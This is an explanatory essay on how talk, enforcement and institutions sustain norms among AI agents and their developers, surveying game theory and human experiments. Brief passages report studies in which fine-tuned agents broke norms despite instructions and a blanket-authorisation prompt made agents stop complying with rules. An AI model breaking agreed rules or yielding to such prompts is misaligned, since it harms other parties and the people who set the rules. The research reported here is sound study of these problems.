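# Shared norms among AI systems and their developers: what talk can do and what enforcement must add

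## What are shared norms, talk, enforcement and coordinating institutions?

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that pursue a goal for someone over many steps. They buy and sell, post, negotiate and write code. People and companies deploy them where they meet agents that work for others. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes marketing agents that compete for attention on social media, and MoltBook, a platform where individual users' personal agents interact with one another. An action that serves one agent's goal may harm the others. The companies that train the models also compete. Agents and companies can both talk and agree on rules, but in either group a party can gain by breaking its agreement. Political philosophers and economists have long studied how far agreement alone gets parties to follow a rule, and what penalties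 add.

In one of Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a lake starts with 3,000 fish, and between four and twenty fishing agents decide in each of 15 rounds how much to catch. The remaining fish breed, but heavy fishing can collapse the stock for everyone. Every agent sees the current stock and what each of the others has caught, and the agents can send public messages. Ye and Steinhardt also gave them a code of conduct and a way to report offenders. If the agents had neither of these and each fished for a different company, the basic problem would remain. Several parties would draw on one resource with no authority over them, and apart from fishing harder, they could influence one another only by talking.

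### When a rule becomes a shared norm

Suppose the agents agree in their messages on a limit of 50 fish per agent per round. The limit is a norm if members of the group expect one another to follow it and disapprove of or penalise breaches. Catches alone cannot show this, because four agents that each take 50 fish may be following a rule, copying one another, or taking the amount that happens to suit them.

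Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, therefore asked agents directly. They used the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between empirical expectations, which are beliefs about how other members usually behave, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about how a member should behave. Twelve agents, in groups of four, played 20 rounds of a game in which each could contribute up to 10 units to a common pool. After each round, the researchers privately asked each agent which contribution was typical and which was socially acceptable. In the version with no discussion, the answers converged over the game. The standard deviation across agents fell from 0.74 to 0.32 units for the typical contribution and from 0.84 to 0.49 for the acceptable one, so the agents agreed more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable.

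The models, GPT-4o-mini and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, were small and, by 2026, old. The agents saw their own earlier answers when they next chose, so the questionnaire was an intervention as well as a measurement, and it raised contributions in all four models by 0.58 to 1.39 units. The experiment is better evidence that expectations and conduct can differ than that these agents had norms in the full sense.

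An agent's expectations about others also depend on what it thinks they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late, but each student thinks she is the only one who knows. Once a student says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. On the lake, every agent might work out privately that 50 fish is a sustainable catch and still fish hard, because it has no reason to think the others have worked it out too. A message that all can read, and that all can see the others reading, removes that particular doubt.

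### What talk can change

The agents' messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them binds no one and changes no one's payoffs. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) points out that an agent also has no direct way to judge another agent's sincerity. Whether these limits matter depends on what the agents have to settle.

Suppose two agents can each fish in the north bay or the south bay, and their nets tangle if they choose the same one. One announces that it will take the north bay, so the other goes south, and neither has any reason to do otherwise. This is a coordination problem, in which each party wants to do its part if the others do theirs, so it hardly matters whether the speaker is sincere.

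The size of the catch poses a different problem. Whatever the others do, an agent that cares only about its own haul does better in the short run by taking more, but if all of them do this, they all lose. This is a social dilemma, and the arithmetic is easier to see in a simpler example than the lake. Four agents have 10 units each, and each either puts all 10 into a common pool or keeps them. The pool multiplies what it receives by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four agents, whether or not they contributed. Economists call this a public goods game. Muralidharan and colleagues used the same group size, stake and multiplier, but their agents could also contribute part of the stake.

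An agent that contributes *c* units therefore ends with 10 − *c* + 0.4 × (the pool before multiplication). Each unit it contributes returns 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the agent.

| How many of the other three contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 0 | 4 | 10 |

If all four agents contribute, each gets 16 units. If one withholds, it gets 22 and the other three get 12 each. If none contribute, each keeps its 10. Whatever the others do, an agent gets 6 more by withholding than by contributing, because it saves 10 units and gives up only the 4 that its own contribution would have returned to it. The other three lose 4 each, or 12 in total, so each act of withholding lowers the group's total by 6. If all four withhold, the total falls from 64 to 40.

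Suppose all four agents now announce that they will contribute. An agent that believes the other three expects 16 if it contributes and 22 if it doesn't. An agent that believes none of them expects 4 if it contributes and 10 if it doesn't. The announcements may change an agent's forecast of what the others will do, but not contributing yields more in either case.

A small alteration to the rules gives the same words real work to do. Let the pool pay out only if all four contribute, and let it keep whatever it has received if anyone holds back. An agent that expects the others to contribute now gets 16 by joining them and 10 by staying out. If it expects even one of them to withhold, joining costs it all 10 units and staying out costs nothing. The dilemma has become a coordination problem, and a credible round of announcements could move the group from 10 each to 16 each. (Whether such announcements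 are credible when they cost nothing is a matter for the theory of cheap talk.)

Norms can change the original game in a similar way. Suppose contributors shun any agent that withholds, and it loses more from being shunned than the 6 units it gained. An agent then does best to contribute if it expects the others to contribute and to shun withholders, and does best to withhold if it expects neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a philosophical tradition that represents norms this way, as equilibria. These are patterns of conduct that no one gains by abandoning alone, sustained by self-fulfilling expectations. On this view, talk can help a group find the better pattern, provided everyone already expects the penalty.

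### Enforcement, and the alternative of making breaches impossible

Enforcement means detecting a breach, ruling that it is one, and attaching a penalty, or sanction, to it. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) count disapproval, the end of a valuable relationship, collective boycott and ostracism among sanctions. In Ye and Steinhardt's lake, the sanction was removing the agent, which then earned nothing more.

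Enforcement attaches consequences to breaking a rule but leaves agents able to break it, whereas regimentation makes the forbidden act impossible. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, gives the example of a train where a passenger without a ticket owes a fine, and a guard removes from the train anyone who refuses to pay. This is enforcement, while a barrier that opens only for ticket-holders would be regimentation. The dissertation gives two drawbacks of such barriers, which are that someone has to be able to build them and that they make no exception for emergencies in which breaking the rule would be right. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) adds a third drawback, the agents' loss of autonomy.

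The first drawback often matters less with software agents than with people, because whoever runs the platform can block an action. A server for the lake could refuse any catch above 50. But this works only for rules that a program can check when an agent acts. Ye and Steinhardt's code of conduct also required honest reporting, and a filter on catch sizes can't stop an agent from misleading the others in a public message. Enforcement is the main option left for that kind of rule, but it raises another difficulty.

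The difficulty is telling a breach from compliance by inspection. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) gives an example in which three robots serve six offices under a rule that no robot may enter an office that another occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. In the first step, one robot leaves office *a* along a corridor with a camera, while the other two enter *a* along corridors without one. Those two break the rule, because *a* was still occupied when they set off, but the monitor sees only the first robot's lawful move and sanctions nobody. Criado and Such reconstruct the unseen moves from the ones the cameras caught, which noticeably increased the number of violations detected in their tests. Sometimes the monitor then learns that a robot broke the rule but not which forbidden move it made. A promise to test a product carefully before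 selling it is much harder to check than a catch limit on the lake, where every agent sees every catch.

### Who does the enforcing

No authority oversees the fishing agents, so only the agents themselves can enforce the limit. Under peer enforcement, the parties report or punish one another, which raises the free-rider problem of the contribution game again. Suppose that one agent withholds its contribution, that a reprimand would bring it back into line, and that the agent delivering the reprimand loses 1 unit. Each of the other three would gain 4 units from the restored contribution, so each would deliver the reprimand if no other agent would, but each would prefer that another did it. Leaving others to punish rule-breakers is called second-order free riding, and if all three do it, the withholder goes unpunished.

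Peers also have to agree on what they are punishing. Hadfield and Weingast put this problem at the centre of their account of law. In their model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can save money by delivering badly. The seller loses more than it saved only if both buyers boycott it for a period. But each buyer has its own idea of what counts as a bad delivery (too late, in the wrong packaging, below the expected quality), and neither can predict how the other will judge a given case. They lack a public classification of conduct as wrongful or not, one that is common knowledge between them. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a court can supply it. None of these needs any force of its own, because the buyers punish the seller by boycotting it.

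A coordinating institution is a recognised body or procedure that states common rules, decides whether they have been broken, and applies or coordinates the penalties. Courts backed by police are coordinating institutions, and so are the guild and the elders. Hadfield and Weingast also have an answer to second-order free riding. If one buyer skips the boycott, the other concludes that collective punishment no longer serves the first buyer's interest, and deterrence collapses for both. Each therefore has a reason to take part even at a loss. The argument assumes that the boycott fails unless everyone joins, so it should be weaker in a large group, where one member's absence makes little difference.

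### Agents and the companies behind them

The same questions come up at a lower level, among AI agents, and at an upper level, among developers (the companies that train AI models). The four players in the contribution game could be four developers, each deciding whether to delay a model until testing is finished. All four share in the public trust that careful testing earns, but each can gain on its rivals by skipping it. The operator, the person or firm that deploys an agent and on whose behalf it acts, is between the two levels.

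Developers and operators shape how agents behave. Ye and Steinhardt trained models on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with fishing or marketing. The resulting agents broke the norms of all three simulated environments more often than agents trained on sound material, despite explicit instructions to follow those norms. Operators can influence agents more directly. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a prompt that included a manager's blanket authorisation reduced compliance to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and enforcement setting. When programs merely execute fixed strategies, as trading algorithms do, Lee, Bu and colleagues would describe a society of the firms that operate them rather than a society of agents (*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, 2026).

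Sanctions must reach the operator or the developer when an operator can delete an agent and start it afresh under a new name. According to *Agent Contracts* (2026), operators typically create an agent for one task and discard it afterwards, so a penalty on the agent itself has no effect. This doesn't apply to agents that persist, such as the fishing agents, which ran for 15 rounds and lost every later catch if removed. To sanction an operator or developer, someone has to be able to find them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, discusses registration for both the most advanced models and autonomous agents. An article in AI Frontiers proposes agent IDs, so that people can trace the harm an agent causes to a responsible party.

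### Hobbes's claim and its two halves

In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) gave the best-known answer to whether talk works without penalties: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". A covenant is a mutual promise about future conduct. Hobbes argued that people will keep such promises only when they can do so safely, and that where no power is strong enough to make it safe, each will rely on his own strength. He thought that banding together would not solve this. A small alliance fails because a small addition to the other side tips the balance, and a large group fails because its members follow their own judgements and fall out once they have no common enemy. He applied the same argument to cities and kingdoms, which, he wrote, behave toward one another as small families once did.

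Hobbes also considered the counterexample of bees and ants, which live together with no coercive power over them. He replied in part that their common good does not differ from their private good, so in present terms they face no social dilemma. He also said that they lack the art of words, which in his account lets people reach agreement but also lets them make good look like evil and evil like good.

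Hobbes's position contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that talk is insufficient, because an agreement will not hold among parties who gain by breaking it unless something penalises the breach. The second is that talk is necessary, because in his account the common power that enforces covenants itself arises from a covenant of every man with every man.

Talk does not seem necessary for shared norms in general. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which builds on Hadfield and Weingast's theory, describes groups whose rules nobody has ever stated and which a newcomer could learn only by watching what gets punished. In Muralidharan and colleagues' experiment, expectations converged among agents that never exchanged a message. Discussion brought expectations closer still (to a standard deviation of 0.10 on what was typical), but adding it to the questionnaire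 did not reliably raise contributions in any of the four models and lowered them by about one unit in Mistral-7B. Talk can therefore bring expectations closer together without making them more generous. It is more plausibly necessary for rules that a group must adopt quickly or has never seen anyone follow.

The claim that talk alone is insufficient is harder to judge, partly because Hobbes attached a stronger claim to it, that enforcement requires a sovereign, one man or one assembly holding everyone's combined force. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers deter the seller without any such authority, so even if talk alone fails, a sovereign may not be necessary. The Knight essay adds that formal enforcement does not happen when police will not arrest and judges will not rule, so a sovereign's enforcement also depends on many people's expectations of one another. Evidence against the weaker claim,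 that talk alone is insufficient, would be an agent that announces it will contribute its 10 units and then does so in a last round, when it could gain 6 by withholding and nobody could respond.

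## What can talk achieve in theory when nothing binds the speakers?

Economists usually assume that each player maximises its own payoff. An agent that gives up 6 units to keep its word in the last round does not fit that assumption, but talk can still matter to players who do. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that words with no direct effect on payoffs can change them indirectly, because listeners act on what they hear. A listener who believes a falsehood may make a bad choice, and a speaker who would share the damage has a reason to tell the truth.

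### Statements about facts

Farrell and Rabin imagine a company, Rayco, that has two jobs to offer Sally but doesn't know her ability. If she would be happier in the job that suits her, she can tell Rayco how able she is, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

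*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when interests partly conflict, a speaker in equilibrium reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she wants Rayco to think it is 10 points higher than it is. She doesn't want to exaggerate further, because she would end up in a job she can't handle. Rayco can't rely on an exact figure from her. If Rayco took it at face value, she would add 10, and if Rayco subtracted 10, she would add 20.

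A vaguer statement can be honest. If Sally can say only "below 30" or "above 30", Rayco's best guess is 15 or 65. If her ability is 20, she would like Rayco to think it is 30. The guess of 15 is closer to that than 65 is, so she admits to being below 30. If her ability is exactly 30, she would like Rayco to think it is 40. That is halfway between the two guesses, so she has no reason to prefer either statement, and this is why the line has to be at 30. A line at 50 would fail, because Sally at 45 would claim to be above it. If she wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, three ranges would work. If she wanted to exaggerate by 25 or more, no division would work, and Rayco should ignore her. By the same reasoning, a developer with some interest in slowing its rivals might credibly tell them that a hazard is serious, but the rivals should not trust its exact estimate of the risk.

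Even when Sally has no reason to lie, there is an equilibrium in which Rayco ignores her and she talks nonsense because she knows she will be ignored. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language. They assume that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Agents built on language models share human languages too, so if talk between them fails, it is more likely because they don't believe each other than because they don't understand each other.

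### Promises about conduct

After making a promise, a speaker can still decide whether to keep it. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker wants to do what she said once others believe her. They call it self-signalling if she wants others to believe it only when it is true.

In the simplest game, Susan and Roberto want to eat together at any of three equally good restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet and nothing if they don't. Because their interests are fully aligned, Susan only needs to tell Roberto that she is going to the second restaurant. Her message is self-committing because, if Roberto believes it, he will go there and she will want to go there too. It is also self-signalling because she would not want him to believe it if she were going elsewhere.

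In the contribution game, the promise "I will contribute my 10 units" fails both tests. The speaker wants the others to believe the promise even if it is false, because their contributions benefit the speaker either way. Once they believe it, the speaker still gains by withholding its own units, so talk changes nothing among players who care only about their own payoffs.

### Aumann's game

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann examined a promise that passes one test and fails the other. Farrell and Rabin retell his game with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. They can catch a stag only by hunting together. Either can catch rabbits alone, and catches more if the other isn't also hunting rabbits. Artemis's payoff comes first in each cell.

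| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunters do best if both hunt stag, but each has to be confident that the other will. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns Artemis 9*p* on average and hunting rabbits earns her 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 7/8.

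Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. The promise is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. But it isn't self-signalling. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 instead of 7 when Calliope hunts stag, so she would make the same promise. If Calliope thought Artemis was 60% likely to hunt stag before the promise, she should still think so after it, and that is well short of the 7/8 she needs to hunt stag herself. Aumann concluded that the agreement conveys no information about what the players will do.

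Farrell and Rabin accepted the force of this argument but suspected that talk would still help the hunters a good deal in coordinating on the stag. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the question with students in Barcelona. In one version the payoffs, in pesetas, were exactly ten times Aumann's. When one member of each pair first sent a written message about what they intended to do, both chose the equivalent of stag in 77 of 90 plays (86%), compared with 17% without messages. In a social dilemma that Charness ran as a control, 79% of senders promised to cooperate but only about a tenth of those did, so the students did not simply feel bound by what they had written.

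Timing also affected the results, which came closer to Aumann's prediction when Charness made senders fix their action before writing the message. Aumann's argument may therefore fit best when a speaker has already decided what to do before choosing what to say. A speaker who is still undecided can consider what to do if the other player believes her, and her best choice is then to hunt stag.

Results were less favourable to talk in an experiment by Clark and colleagues, described by Charness, in which both players sent messages. Players announced the cooperative choice 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. The less favourable results may be partly because a player gained more from a successful lie than in Aumann's game, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

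Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, suggest why such promises reassure. In their model, players are unsure how carefully the other has thought. The most naive player picks an action at random and announces it truthfully, having no reason to lie. A slightly more sophisticated listener assumes the speaker is naive, believes the message and chooses the same action. A speaker who thinks one step further expects such a listener, so she announces stag and hunts it, which earns her 9 rather than 8. The explanation depends on players telling the truth whenever a lie would gain them nothing. Unequal stakes can also weaken the effect of talk. Agranov, in *Communication in stag hunt games*, found that talk had only a limited effect unless both players gained from the better outcome.

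The all-or-nothing version of the contribution game, in which the pool pays out only if everyone contributes, is easier than Aumann's game because an agent that plans to keep its 10 units ends with 10 whatever the others do. It gains nothing by persuading them to contribute, so even a slight dislike of lying would keep it from making a false promise. Charness reports an experiment by Cooper and colleagues on a similar two-player game, where the safe choice paid 800 whatever the other player did and joint cooperation paid 1,000 each. In the later rounds, both players cooperated in 0% of cases without messages, 53% when one player could send a message and 90% when both could.

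A modest penalty would remove Aumann's objection. Suppose someone fines Artemis 2 units if she promises to hunt stag and then hunts rabbits. A successful lie now earns her 6 units, while admitting that she will hunt rabbits earns her 7. Artemis would therefore make the promise only if she meant it, so Calliope can believe her. The promise is no longer cheap talk, because making it exposes her to a fine. Any fine above 1 unit would work, because without a fine a successful lie earns her only 1 unit more than admitting the truth. In the contribution game, the fine would have to exceed the 6 units that an agent gains by withholding.

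### Talk when successful strategies spread

In evolutionary models, players follow fixed strategies instead of calculating, and others tend to copy the strategies that earn more. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) applies this approach to a social dilemma in which players can first signal that they intend to cooperate. Some players always signal and cooperate, and others never do either. Conditional cooperators signal but cooperate only with players who also signal, while strategic defectors signal and then defect. The last two strategies have their payoffs reduced to account for the reasoning they require.

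When any player could meet any other, talk sustained cooperation only when payoffs had little influence on whom players copied. If reasoning did not reduce a player's payoff, the strategic defectors took over. This is Aumann's problem again, since defectors send the same signal as cooperators and the signal therefore does not show who will cooperate.

The result changed when Song and colleagues placed the players on a grid where each dealt only with four neighbours. Cooperators could then form clusters and earn most of their payoffs from one another. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, extended the model to all eight combinations of signal and response. In their model, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns nothing, while a player who exploits a cooperator earns 1 + *r* and the victim loses *r*.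 High levels of cooperation survived up to an *r* of about 0.3 with all eight strategies, compared with about 0.15 in the four-strategy version.

One reason was a strategy that the earlier model had left out. Its followers never signal, defect against anyone who does, and cooperate with anyone who stays silent. In a mild dilemma, four strategies chased one another around the grid:

- Unconditional defectors are silent too, so they exploit these silent cooperators and replace them.
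- Conditional cooperators then invade the defectors, because they cooperate among themselves and refuse to cooperate with silent players.
- Unconditional cooperators replace the conditional ones, because they save the cost of reasoning.
- The silent cooperators exploit the unconditional cooperators, who always signal, and the cycle starts again.

No strategy won outright, and cooperators kept recovering. In a harsher dilemma (*r* = 0.2), strategic defectors disrupted this pattern at intermediate reasoning costs by sending false signals to conditional cooperators.

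Some of the cooperation came from the grid rather than from talk. In the mild dilemma, clusters of unconditional cooperators persisted without signals even when reasoning reduced payoffs too much for any conditional strategy to survive. Talk contributed more in the harsher dilemma, where cooperation collapsed once conditional strategies could no longer survive. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) then let players occasionally adopt a strategy at random. Cooperation peaked when about one update in a thousand was random, but it barely rose in a population where everyone could meet everyone.

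These models reduce talk to a single signal that nobody misreads, so they are a rough guide to agents that negotiate in full sentences. But they suggest that it matters whether agents keep dealing with the same few partners. Agents that meet once as strangers on an open platform are more like the mixed population, where signals did little good.

### What talk adds to a norm

The most obvious use of talk, besides making promises, is choosing among several workable rules. This is easy if nobody minds which rule is chosen, but Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that even a small conflict of interest prevents complete coordination.

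Suppose two agents must use the same data format, and each prefers its own. An agent gets 2 if both use its format, 1 if both use the other's and nothing if they differ. Without talk, and with nothing to settle which agent should give way, each chooses its own format two-thirds of the time in equilibrium. They match four times out of nine, and each averages 0.67. Now suppose they announce formats at the same time, follow the announcements if they agree and otherwise play as before. Each then announces its own format four times out of five, and its expected payoff rises to 0.93. More rounds of announcements bring the payoff closer to 1, which an agent would get by always giving in, but perfect coordination would average 1.5.

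Farrell and Rabin note that a rigid convention may work better than talk in such cases, and that the problem disappears if both parties know who is in charge. A coordinating institution could therefore help with a rule that nobody wants to break just by having the recognised right to choose the rule.

Talk can also reveal what the parties want and can accept, within the limits that Sobel and Crawford found. If one fishing agent needs at least 40 fish a round to cover its costs, the others need to know this to find a catch limit it would accept. A mediator may help here too. Farrell and Rabin observe that a mediator can question each side privately and promise to pass on only part of an answer, depending on what the other side has said. If two developers are each unwilling to be the first to disclose a problem with a model, both might still tell such a mediator.

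A group can also benefit from stating what counts as a breach, even if its members don't trust each other's promises. Four agents that agree to "fish moderately" may have four different limits in mind, while "no more than 50 fish" sets a single limit. A stated limit provides the public classification that the two buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model lacked. Even if an agent that intends to cheat helps write the limit, the others can still use it to decide whom to punish. If the agents settle the limit in public messages, it also becomes common knowledge.

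### Norms that arise without talk

At least one large class of norms can arise without talk, contrary to Hobbes's claim that talk is necessary. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume (1740) described two men rowing a boat who fall into a common stroke without exchanging promises. David Lewis developed the idea in *Convention* (1969), defining a convention as a regularity that people follow in a recurring coordination problem because they expect the others to follow it, and would want to follow only if the others did. Past behaviour can create that expectation without any negotiation.

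Language models can do something similar. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had pairs of agents play a naming game, in which each agent picks a name from a list and the pair succeeds if the names match. The agents saw a history of earlier choices and payoffs but did not discuss which name to adopt. Whole populations still converged on one name.

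It is less clear how much of this was convention in Lewis's sense, because the agents often favoured one name from the start. The population settled on X over Y in all 40 runs, and on Alice over Bob in all 40. With F and J the split was 24 runs to 16, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. This last case looks more like a convention that could have gone either way. In the others, a shared inclination probably explains much of the agreement, and agents built on different models may not share it.

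An unspoken convention can also be a poor one. Farrell and Rabin's diners have a fourth option, an inferior restaurant at the railway station, where meeting is worth only 1 unit to each. If people in that town usually meet at the station, Susan and Roberto may go there when they can't communicate, and each get 2 units less than a short conversation would have brought them.

Conventions of this kind cover names, formats, meeting places and rules about who goes first, where each party wants to do what the others do. The naming game rewarded agents for matching, so nobody had to disapprove of a mismatch or penalise it. But a self-interested agent will follow a rule against overfishing only if it expects a penalty for breaking it. A group can learn its penalties by watching, but only if breaches are common and visible enough. Agents in a naming game get feedback after every round, but a developer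 may skip a safety test without its rivals seeing, so they would have little chance to learn a rule about testing unless someone stated it.

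## What do experiments with people show about promises and penalties?

In laboratory experiments, people keep many promises that purely self-interested players would break. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results. Letting players talk first raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points on average.

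In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) combined 45 estimates of how talking affects cooperation. On average, people who could talk cooperated more than people who couldn't by about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the typical person in a group that talks is more cooperative than about 84% of people in groups that don't. The effect was stronger in larger groups, and whether people talked before or during the game made no significant difference. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (*d* = 1.21) than for written messages (*d* = 0.46). The figure for written messages is the closer comparison for AI agents that negotiate in text.

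### Talk and fines in a shared resource

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), the best-known test of Hobbes's claim, compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine one another, and groups that could do both.

Each group had eight players, who received either 10 or 25 tokens in every round. A player could put tokens into outside work, which paid a fixed 5 cents per token, or into a shared resource, which paid less per token the more the group put in. The group's gain over outside work was proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), where *X* was the total number of tokens it put into the shared resource. The gain was largest at 36 tokens and zero at 72.

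Self-interested players will overuse the resource. Suppose the other seven put in 8 tokens each, 56 in total. A player who adds *x* tokens gets a gain proportional to *x*(16 − *x*), so her best choice is also 8. The group then puts in 64 tokens and gets only about 39% of the possible gain.

In the groups with fines, a player could pay a fee after each round to deduct a fine from someone else's earnings. Ostrom (2002) reports the following averages for groups with 25 tokens per player in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*.

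| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use fines set by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then use fines the group voted for | 93% | 90% |

A single conversation more than doubled the players' gain, even though they then chose anonymously and nobody enforced their agreements. Players broke their agreements 25% of the time after a single conversation, and 13% of the time when they could talk before every round.

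Repeated talk also let players scold cheats, although they saw only the group's total and couldn't tell who had cheated. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, quotes one such complaint, "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and reports that remarks like this often got offenders to keep to the agreement again. A reproach is a mild sanction, so the groups that talked only once are the better test of talk without penalties.

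Talk worked best when players had the least to gain from cheating. With 10 tokens per player, repeated talk raised the average from 34% to 99% of the possible gain, and players exceeded the agreed amount in only 19 of 368 decisions. The formula above shows why cooperation was harder with the larger endowment. If a group agrees on 36 tokens, each player's share averages 4.5. A player with 10 tokens can nearly double her gain by cheating and putting in all 10, while a player with 25 can multiply hers by about two and a half by putting in 20.

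The conversations seem to have done more than help players work out the best joint strategy. When another researcher, Moir, only told players which joint strategy would earn the most, they used the resource less in the next round and then went back to using it as before. Players also seemed to value talking for its own sake. In some groups, they could talk only if enough of them paid for it. Each player could have left the cost to the others, yet these groups averaged around 80%.

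Fines without talk raised the gain from 21% to 37%, but the fees and fines cost more than the improvement was worth. Players mostly fined those who had overused the resource. A few who had been fined retaliated against players who had invested little, whom they suspected of having fined them.

Combining promises with penalties worked much better, especially when groups chose their own fines, though that last result comes from only a few groups. Ostrom and her colleagues invited experienced players back and let six groups decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four groups adopted fines, and their members broke the agreement only 4% of the time. The other two, which didn't adopt their own agreement, had a defection rate of 42% and got 56% of the possible gain. The four groups may have started with more cooperative people, so the vote and the fines may not explain the whole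 difference.

Field evidence is consistent with the laboratory result. Ostrom describes a comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. Systems governed by farmers did better than government ones on physical condition, water supply and crop yields. The farmers met, made their own rules, appointed monitors and penalised offenders. The comparison was not randomised, but the analysis controlled for differences in terrain and size.

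In later experiments, fines alone did even worse. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a computer game in which participants collected tokens from a common pool, and communication helped them more than costly fines did. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, peer punishment did not increase cooperation or the yield of a shared resource, whether or not the players could also make informal agreements. The agreements were significantly more effective than punishment.

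### When people pay to punish

Punishment has worked much better in the contribution game. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) found that people punished free riders heavily, even at a cost to themselves and with no material benefit, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. The group size and return per unit were the same as in the earlier four-agent example. Without punishment, contributions declined over ten rounds. When the same four people stayed together and could punish one another, more than 80% contributed everything in the last round.

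In a second experiment, published in *Nature* in 2002 as *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after each of six rounds so that nobody met the same person twice. A punisher paid 1 unit to take 3 from another participant and could not benefit if that person behaved better later. Even so, 84% of the 240 participants punished at least once. In about three-quarters of cases, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less. Fehr and Henrich use the term strong reciprocity for this willingness to reward kindness and punish unfairness, even between strangers who will never meet again.

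The difference between the two games may come from how easily people can recognise a breach. In the contribution game, full cooperation means giving everything, and everyone can see who has given less. With a shared resource, the best total to take is somewhere between nothing and everything, and the group has to work out that total and divide it before anyone can tell who has taken too much. Someone fined without an agreed limit may not know what the fine was for. Such a group lacks the public classification that Hadfield and Weingast describe. This would explain why a conversation made fines so much more useful in Ostrom's experiment, although the games also differed in other ways.

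Punishment lowers a group's earnings at first, even where it raises contributions, so *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50. In the long games, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it, even after paying for it, because the threat alone eventually kept contributions high. Short experiments can therefore make penalties look worse than they would be for a group that stays together.

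People do not always see the advantage of sanctions beforehand. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let 84 participants choose in each of 30 rounds between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions could pay 1 unit to either take 3 from another member or give that member 1. Only about a third of the participants chose this group at the start. Over the following rounds they could see what everyone earned, and by the end more than 90% had joined the group with sanctions and were contributing nearly everything. Contributions in the other group fell to almost nothing. Participants couldn't talk, so people can converge on a demanding norm through penalties and observation alone, at least when it is obvious what the norm should be.

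People given the power to punish sometimes use it on cooperators as well as offenders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the contribution game with students and similar participants in 16 cities. In some cities people punished almost only those who gave less than they did, while in others they punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in several this cancelled the benefit of punishment. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 of 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. Revenge seems to explain part of the pattern, since people who had been punished could punish those they suspected of doing it. Punishment of cooperators was also more common where the rule of law was weak and where people disapproved less of offences such as tax evasion. With 16 cities, it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered.

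Penalties still increase cooperation on average. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 effect sizes, reports an effect of 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for rewards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Punishment worked better when people stayed in the same group, and incentives worked better when they cost something to administer. Whether the incentives came from a central source or from the players themselves made no clear difference. These effect sizes measure cooperation, not what players have left after the fines, so they don't rule out that a central authority wastes less or makes fewer mistakes.

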